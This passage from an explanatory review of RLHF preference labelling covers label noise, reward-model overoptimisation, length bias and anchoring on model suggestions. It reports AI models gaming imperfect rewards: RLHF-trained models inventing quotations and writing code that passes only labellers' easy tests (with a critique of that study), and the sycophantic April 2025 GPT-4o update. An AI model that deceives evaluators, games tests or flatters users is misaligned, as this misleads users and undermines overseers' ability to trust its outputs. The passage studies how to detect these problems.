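The paper's own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the loss look small, because a model that guesses gets half of the pairs right. If the best accuracy was 70%, a model that keeps 79% of it is right about 55% of the time and has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95% is right 66.5% of the time and has lost less than a fifth. The worst result came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback,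 every model kept at least 93%.

Flipping labels also made the reward models less confident. The probabilities they gave to the better answer moved towards 50%, as expected from the flip example. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't change when a probability drops from 80% to 55%. *Aligning to Illusions* found the same pattern in the label-swapping experiment described earlier.

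Lower confidence can be an improvement if the reward model was overconfident. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on UltraFeedback, the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true fell from 18 percentage points to 9.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor training target

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found more serious damage when a developer relies on the reward model's scores. They simulated labellers with 13 differently prompted language models and flipped some of their choices. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

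They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels. At 25%, the lowest level that produced overoptimisation, increasing n first improved the answers and then made them worse, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Answers also declined this way with reward models trained on real crowd workers' choices. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and no flips, the answers kept improving up to the largest n tested, 1,024.

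Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Before this training, people preferred the language model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. The figure was 43% after training on the noisy simulated labels and 50% after training on the GPT-4 labels. The noisy labels also came from a mixture of simulated labellers, so the flips may not explain the whole difference.

The 25% figure comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 preference pairs, and the next lower level tested was 17.5%, so 25% isn't a general safety limit. Dubois and colleagues suspect that variability among real labellers contributes to overoptimisation. One person's choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, but that figure includes sincere disagreement as well as mistakes.

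A reward model can do well on ordinary test pairs and still fail when a developer uses it to search for the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that one answer in 200 contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model wrongly scores these answers above all others. About 1% of random test pairs include such an answer, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, would select an answer with an invented quotation about 8% of the time. Best-of-1,024 sampling would do so about 99% of the time.

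Random errors can create such faults because they cancel out only where there are enough labels. Suppose the training data contain 100 rare types of bad answer, each appearing in five comparisons that it should lose. If labellers flip 25% of their choices, the majority of the five labels will be wrong for about 10 of the 100 types. If they flip 17.5%, it will be wrong for about four. A reward model can partly correct such errors by learning from similar answers, but a search for high scores will find those that remain.

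Reinforcement learning carries the same risk because it makes high-scoring answers more common. In AlpacaFarm, performance peaked after 40–80 of the run's 390 training steps. The developer could not have used the reward model's test accuracy to decide when to stop, because the reward model doesn't change during this stage.

### Errors on close pairs

Labellers make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good. To represent this, Sun and colleagues use the calculation from the second model of effort described earlier, but multiply the true score gap by the labeller's ability, which can exceed 1, instead of by effort.

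The table compares the effect of flipping 20% of all labels with that of halving every score gap:

| True preference for A | True gap | Gap after 20% flips | Gap when errors concentrate on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 2.30 |

When every label is equally likely to be flipped, the reward model can hardly distinguish a clear winner from an overwhelming one. Errors that follow Sun and colleagues' formula keep the gaps between scores in proportion, so a developer can restore their size by multiplying all the scores by the same number. Ranking two nearly equal answers in the wrong order also does less harm than preferring a plainly bad answer.

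Even so, a dataset with many close pairs contains many wrong labels. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, labellers choose the better answer 67% of the time. Doubling either the labellers' ability or the spread of quality among the answers raises this to 78%. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest having labellers compare answers to different prompts, since these usually differ more in quality. This improved reward models in their experiments, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar. But the labellers in those experiments were reward models, not people, and a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than an answer to a tax question.

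Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how clear preferences affect the quality lost by trusting a reward model's first choice. Their upper limit on this loss is proportional to

(squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 - 2α))

Here an α of 0 means no assumption about how clear people's preferences are, while an α close to 1 means the best answer almost always has a clear lead. If the squared error falls to a thousandth of its former value, the limit falls to a tenth when α is 0, but almost to a thousandth when α is close to 1. It falls further in the second case because small scoring errors seldom change which answer comes first when it has a clear lead. The limit applies to the worst case and doesn't predict the loss on a particular dataset.

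### Human and formula labels in control tasks

Simulated robots, unlike chatbot replies, have an exact measure of quality to compare human preferences with. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), people watched pairs of clips of a two-legged figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. For comparison, they generated labels from the formula that defines success in each task.

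The table shows performance as a percentage of what the figure achieved when trained directly on the formula:

| Task | First round: human labels | First round: formula labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: formula labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 66% | 54% | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 87% | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 101% | 96% | 53% | 60% |

Human labels worked better than the formula's labels after the first of ten rounds, when the figure's movements were mostly random. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call a pair a tie, while the formula almost always picked a winner, even between two useless movements. After the last round, the formula's labels worked better. The researchers suggest this is because people could no longer tell good movements from slightly better ones.

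With 50 votes per pair, individual mistakes should mostly cancel out, so the later shortfall probably includes systematic error. The figure trained on human labels for "walk" had learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground, which may be a sign of such error. People may have rewarded lively movement regardless of the task. However, the researchers judged performance by the same formula that produced the synthetic labels, which gives those labels an advantage.

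People agreed with each other more as their labels became less useful than the formula's. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Keeping only the pairs with the highest agreement didn't reliably help. In a first-round test, that selection reached 55% on standing and 56% on walking, while a random selection reached 66% and 87%. It did slightly better than random on running, but by less than the normal variation between runs. Keeping the pairs with the lowest agreement was worse than random on all three tasks.

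### Length and lists

Dubois and colleagues found that their human labellers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and preferred answers with lists 69% of the time. The length bonus of 0.5 in the earlier example would produce the same 62% between answers of equal quality. But some of the longer answers may have been better because they explained more. A developer could measure the bias itself by padding some answers without adding information and seeing how often labellers choose the padded version.

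Training on such preferences made the outputs longer. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters before the researchers used the preference data. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570, and reinforcement learning lengthened the answers further. When asked for common causes of stress, the model gave a one-sentence list before training and a numbered list that explained each cause afterward.

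The same preference for longer answers can distort the evaluation. Human judges gave the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning a win rate of 55%, compared with 53% for ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think this explains the surprising result. In a separate test with a simulated judge and no limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and their model's was 44%. That judge may also favour length, so the second test doesn't show how much better ChatGPT's answers were.

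When the same people label the training and test data, a reward model that learns their bias gets a higher test score than one that ignores it. In the length example, labellers choose the longer, worse answer 55% of the time, so a reward model that chooses it matches 55% of the test labels for that pair, while one that chooses the better answer matches 45%. The developer can detect this problem only with known answers or judges without the same bias.

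### Fatigue and strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, published in September 2026, proposes a way to investigate whether labellers' state distorts their choices, but doesn't measure any effect. It focuses on labellers under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, and suggests that they may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice.

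To show how such a shift would affect the trained model, the paper uses hypothetical figures in which strain affects 20% of the labels and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, which gives a score gap of 0.12. With a drift penalty of 0.1, an ideally trained model would have 3.3 times the odds of giving the comforting reply.

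Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. If people in groups of n have a correlation of ρ between their judgements, the number of independent labellers is roughly the total divided by

1 + (n - 1) × ρ

If 1,000 people are split into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between people in the same group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF labellers. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so it doesn't show how strain affects choices between chatbot replies.

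The proposed audit would collect at least five replies from each model to each of 200 prompts, some about distress and others neutral. It would measure features such as how soon a reply offers comfort. The planned pilot compares three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. It could show whether the measurements are reliable and whether the versions differ, but not whether strained labellers caused any difference, because the training data and methods also differ between versions.

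A developer with access to individual labels could test this more directly. If items appear in random order, labellers' choices early and late in a shift should be similar on average. If the share of votes for longer or more comforting replies rises during the shift while the instructions and models stay the same, that would suggest that the labellers' state matters. Comparing randomly assigned long and short shifts would give stronger evidence that working time is the cause.

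### Training methods that allow for errors

A developer who knows the rate of random errors can use the Crowd-BT formula described earlier with the same reliability for every labeller. An error rate of 20% gives a reliability of 0.8, and the reward model can then match a 68% share of labels for A with the true gap of 1.39.

The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair and that the developer enters the right error rate. If the real rate is 10% but the developer enters 20%, an 80% preference for A produces 74% of labels for A, which the correction converts to an estimated preference of 90%. The correction restores the average size of the gaps, but it can't recover the information lost to flipped labels, and it magnifies chance variation. With a rate of 20%, a three-point error in the share of labels becomes a five-point error in the estimated preference.

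A more cautious developer can use label smoothing, which means training on each choice of A as, say, 90% for A and 10% for B. This stops one label from pushing the score gap beyond 2.20, but it also narrows gaps that random errors have already narrowed. If 68% of labels choose A, the gap would be 0.59 instead of 0.75. Using the same percentages for every label also treats an obvious choice as no more certain than a close one.

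Sun and colleagues tested a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The developer uses the classifier's output as the answer's score, without trying to recover exact probabilities. In their simulations, 5–38% of the labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier lost less quality as errors increased. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final judgement of quality, so the test doesn't show how the method handles biases that people share.

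The robust method described earlier, which gives each pair its own adjustable term, assumes that errors are rare enough to stand out. Rolnick and colleagues recommend larger training batches for noisy image data, which help when the effects of wrong labels cancel out. If labellers all favour longer answers, the robust method will treat that bias as part of the normal pattern, and larger batches will reduce random variation but leave the bias in place.

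Developers can correct for a known bias by adding a separate term for it to the model. In the length example, the model would estimate a 0.5 bonus for longer answers and leave it out when scoring, which would restore the shorter answer's lead of 0.3. Developers can't tell from ordinary preference labels alone how much of the bonus is bias and how much reflects useful detail, so they also need evidence such as the padded answers. Removing the whole effect of length would penalise answers that are longer for a good reason.

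Stopping training early limits the damage from errors the developer hasn't identified. The developer compares outputs from different points in training and keeps the version that judges like best. This requires judges who don't share the labellers' biases. If both groups favour longer answers, the judges may choose the version that writes the most rather than the one that answers best.

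## How labels change as the models improve

Training on human labels changes a model's outputs, so developers repeatedly collect labels on the latest model's outputs and train on them. Over several cycles, old labels go out of date, choosing between outputs gets harder, and errors that people can't see make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Labellers also begin to work from the model's suggestions.

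### One cycle of collection and training

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the cycle in detail. A labeller wrote a prompt, saw replies from two variants of the model, chose the better reply and marked how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million such choices in weekly batches and trained better reward models as the batches came in. For each new version of the chat model, it generated several replies per prompt, scored them with its best reward model so far and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring replies. Labellers then compared replies from the latest version. Meta trained five versions this way, adding reinforcement learning towards the end.

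Meta collected new labels before each round because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it has seen. For example, if the first chat model often ignores the question, the early labels mostly train the reward model to give irrelevant replies low scores. Those labels contain little information about which of two relevant replies is better, which is the comparison the reward model needs to make once the chat model stays on topic.

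Old data can still be useful. Meta kept public preference datasets in its training mix because they did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. The third version of its model, fine-tuned only on answers from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of the same kind, each with new preference judgements. Labellers could also edit the reply they had chosen, which gave three ranked replies instead of two. An edit can give the reward model a training example better than anything the current model produced.

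Public datasets go out of date too, and nobody refreshes them. Wang and colleagues collected the replies in HelpSteer3-Preference from 17 models, chosen because they were popular in August 2024. A developer who trains on this dataset in late 2026 is using opinions about replies from models more than two years old.

The most direct way to check a reward model as the models improve is to use a new test set for each round. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, so it could test a reward model on the newest outputs. However, it reported accuracy on all the batches combined, which can hide a drop in accuracy on the latest batch. Gold questions also need replacing as the models improve. If the wrong reply in a gold question has a fault that current models no longer show, labellers will find the question too easy and may recognise it as a test.

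### A newer case: Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled recent conversations, had trained labellers compare replies or rewrite poor ones, and then trained new reward models and a new chat model. The team capped each character at 3% of the conversations to keep the samples varied.

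The team released eight versions after the public launch and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven increased engagement, but with version 12 the share of users who engaged hardly changed (+0.05%) and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

The reward model's scores had shown warning signs. On prompts from real users, it scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had overfitted to the user conversations used to build the reward model, a case of overoptimisation. They now stop and check when the win rate exceeds 65% or differs widely between the two sets of prompts. The 65% limit comes from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would have to find their own.

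Even before launch, the reward model had overestimated how much each new version improved on the last. It rated the new version higher 54–58% of the time, while people preferred it only 50–53% of the time. A developer can compare these two figures in every round to see whether the reward model is drifting away from human preferences.

### When both outputs are good

Win rates just above 50% also show how hard the comparisons had become. If people prefer the new version 52% of the time, a developer needs about 2,400 independent comparisons before the margin of error excludes a tie.

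As Llama 2 improved, its labellers marked more pairs of responses as near-ties. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of pairs where they called one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of near-ties, where they called one "negligibly better" or were unsure. The same reward model would be 66% accurate if the pairs were split equally among the four levels of preference strength, but 62% accurate if half were near-ties and the rest were split equally among the other three levels.

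A reward model's accuracy can fall on new outputs because the old labels are out of date or because the new pairs are harder to judge. To find out which, a developer can have several people label the same new pairs. If they agree with each other as often as people did on earlier pairs, the reward model is probably out of date, and fresh labels should help. If they agree less often, the pairs are harder, as OpenAI's researchers found when they compared two summaries from the same model.

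People also contradict themselves more on close pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the second figure could plausibly be from 41% to 74%. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

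Llama 3's developers made a similar choice and left pairs with similar replies out of training. This raises the cost of each usable label as models improve, because fewer pairs have a clear winner. Collecting 10,000 usable labels takes 20,000 comparisons if half of all pairs have a clear winner, and 50,000 if only a fifth do. Leaving out similar pairs also gives the developer no information about the close choices that a strong model faces most often.

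### When the labeller can't see the mistake

Two outputs can also look equally good because the labeller doesn't know enough to tell them apart. OpenAI studied this problem in code review by training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on mistakes in ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

To know where the mistakes were, researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also checked that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This method produces difficult gold questions from a current model's outputs, and a developer can repeat it whenever the model changes.

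Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results first to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one.

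The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with CriticGPT's comments. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without comments, a second labeller rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

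The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported something, and some reviewers may have accepted a wrong complaint, so the difference doesn't mean that unaided people miss three-quarters of serious problems. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether labels made with its help produce a better model, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

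Labellers' lack of knowledge is harder to spot in the labels than a near-tie, because they may agree confidently on the wrong answer. An expert audit can tell the two apart. The developer gives a random sample to specialists who have enough time and don't see the original labels. If the specialists also find the outputs equally good, the tie is real. If they see a clear winner, the developer needs different labellers or better tools.

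### Training towards approval

Mistakes that labellers can't spot are also more likely to survive training than mistakes they can. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them wrong, and labellers approve 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Training on the approved answers lowers the error rate from 50% to 31%. But the labellers have already rejected the 30 errors they could spot, so if they judge the same way again, they will catch none of the remaining 20.

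*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in a large set.

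For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

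They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. They paid more for correct judgements.

| Task | People's error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
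| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times. People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests but failed others.

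The reading task was very hard because labellers had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. They could only search for relevant parts, and their error rates before RLHF were already 41–43%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With time to read the passages, they would probably have caught more of the invented quotations.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report more serious problems, which they found by examining the code. During training, the reward models for the reading task received the question and the argument but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether the argument was true. The model being trained received only the start of the passage. In about 86–88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question,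 so the model could raise its score only by making its argument sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above guessing, so the missing text explains much of the difference. However, the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so the newer model or the reasoning step mattered as well.

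They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions were cut short in about a third of cases. Wen and colleagues' error rates are still good evidence that people accept more wrong outputs after a model has trained on a reward that can't detect the errors, but weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

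The clearest sign of this problem is that labellers approve a larger share of outputs while the share that is correct stays flat. In each round, developers can check for this by giving labellers new gold questions made from the latest model's wrong outputs and tracking how many of those outputs they accept. Gold questions written before training would miss the change because they contain the kinds of mistakes people already notice.

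### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after training had pushed the model towards pleasing users. The updated version, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses why an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In an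 earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. With 20% of the weight on the thumbs reward, the frank reply leads by 0.2 (0.8 × 0.5 - 0.2 × 1.0). With 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, and in its account it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

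OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small test seemed to like it. That test also measured approval, so it had the same weakness as the thumbs data. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery, and it released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

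Gold questions that test for flattery are fairly easy to write. A user might state something false or announce a reckless plan, and the correct choice is the reply that expresses disagreement. These questions can show whether a reward model or a group of labellers favours agreement.

Meta's chat-character team handled user reactions more cautiously. It found them noisy even after heavy filtering, so it made trained labellers' preferences the main reward and used only two user signals, both to help select training examples. But the team's aim was engagement, and if flattery keeps people talking, it will score as an improvement on a test that measures engagement.

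### Labelling from a model's suggestion

As models improve, correcting their work becomes faster than labelling from scratch. The best-documented example is outlining objects in images. In *Segment Anything*, Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of outlines in three stages. In the first, labellers clicked on an object, a model drew the outline, and the labellers corrected it with a digital brush. The researchers retrained the model six times on the results, and the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. Some of that drop may have come from the labellers' practice rather than the better model.

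In the second stage, the model filled in the outlines it was confident about, and labellers added the objects it had missed. These objects were harder to outline, so the time per outline rose back to 34 seconds. In the last stage, the model outlined everything in 11 million images without labellers. This produced 1.1 billion outlines, compared with about 10 million from the first two stages.

Later projects shifted people's work further from drawing towards checking. For *SAM 2* (2024), a version of SAM for video, a model in the labelling tool cut the time per frame from 37.8 seconds to 4.5. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports a similar gain for surgical videos, from 3 outlines a minute by hand to 26 with a model. In *COCONut* (2024), people edited a model's proposals, then experts checked the results and had poor ones relabelled.

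*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) automated much of the checking as well. Labellers first accepted or rejected outlines a model had proposed and checked whether it had missed any objects. The team then trained language models on these decisions to do the same checks, which roughly doubled the speed of the work. People then concentrated on the images that failed these checks.

### Suggestions that people leave in place

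Labellers who start from a suggestion tend to stay close to it even when it is wrong, a tendency called anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), described earlier, a model's suggestions moved crowd workers' labels towards its own. The task was deliberately ambiguous, so the labels that moved weren't necessarily worse, and the paper leaves open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

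OpenAI's code study gives more direct evidence, because a comment about a bug that doesn't exist is simply wrong. Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but added new ones less often. Their finished reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by people who worked without it, so the contractors had removed some of the false comments and kept others. Their reviews were also more complete than those of people working alone.

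In a dataset, anchoring can look like high quality. Labellers make few changes, work quickly and agree with each other, because they all started from the same suggestion. To see what the labellers missed, the developer needs labels made without suggestions. Suppose blind relabelling of a random sample shows that the model's suggestions are wrong on 10% of items, but labellers changed the suggestion on only 4% of items. Even if every change fixed a mistake, 60% of the wrong suggestions are still in the data. The next model will then learn these mistakes as human labels and suggest them again.

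The SAM 2 team could make this kind of comparison because, in the first phase, people had outlined objects in every frame without help from the video model. The team measured how many later outlines matched these with an IoU above 0.75. This threshold is lenient, since an outline that leaves out a wheel making up a tenth of a car, but is otherwise exact, passes with an IoU of 0.9.

A developer can also plant mistakes to measure how closely labellers check the tool's suggestions. For example, the tool can sometimes suggest an outline that leaves out a wheel, and the developer can record what share of labellers add it. The developer then has to correct any planted mistakes that labellers missed.

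Another approach is to hide the model's suggestion until the labeller has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what sentences in several languages reveal about the speaker, did this to keep people's first judgements independent. An expert then relabelled the items on which people and the model disagreed. The model had sometimes been right, for example when it took the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

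If labellers answer before seeing the model's suggestion, the developer can measure anchoring by counting how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This loses the time saved by correcting a suggestion, so it suits quick choices better than detailed outlines. For outlines, a developer can use it on a small random sample. In either case, an expert who reviews only the disagreements will miss mistakes that the person and the model both made.

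### What people still label in 2026

Automatic tests have largely replaced preference judgements where a program can check the answer, as with much mathematics and code. Lambert reports that models also write most of the example answers that people used to write. While building Llama 2, Meta compared 180 human-written examples with its own model's outputs. The outputs were often just as good, so Meta moved more of its labelling effort to preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, quotes the Llama 3 team as saying that models generated most of its training data.

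AI judges have taken over much of the routine checking too. Nie and colleagues used them to count ignored instructions, preachy replies and needless refusals. Carion and colleagues trained an outlining model and AI checkers on human labels, then used them to build a dataset of 1.4 billion outlines without human involvement.

Some developers have automated most preference judgements as well. In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified a small set of pairs under strict rules, and language models used these as a guide to label more. The developers prioritised pairs similar to those the reward model had judged wrongly or with low confidence. In the second stage, two reward models, one trained only on the human-verified labels, selected data from a much larger pool without further human work. An error in the human-verified labels can therefore spread to many labels that nobody checks.

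People still do most of the labelling where there is no trusted answer for an automated system to use. Three experts labelled the test items for SAM 3, partly because a phrase such as "large" or "cozy" can have more than one valid reading. The project's AI checker for missing objects needed new human labels before it could be used on new kinds of images. The main reward for Meta's chat characters still depended on trained labellers. Professionals write the rubrics that are used to score answers in fields such as finance and law.

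When measurements of a model conflict with what testers notice, people also decide whether to release it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give its testers' impressions more weight and to block a release over problems such as deception or a change in personality, even when user tests look good.
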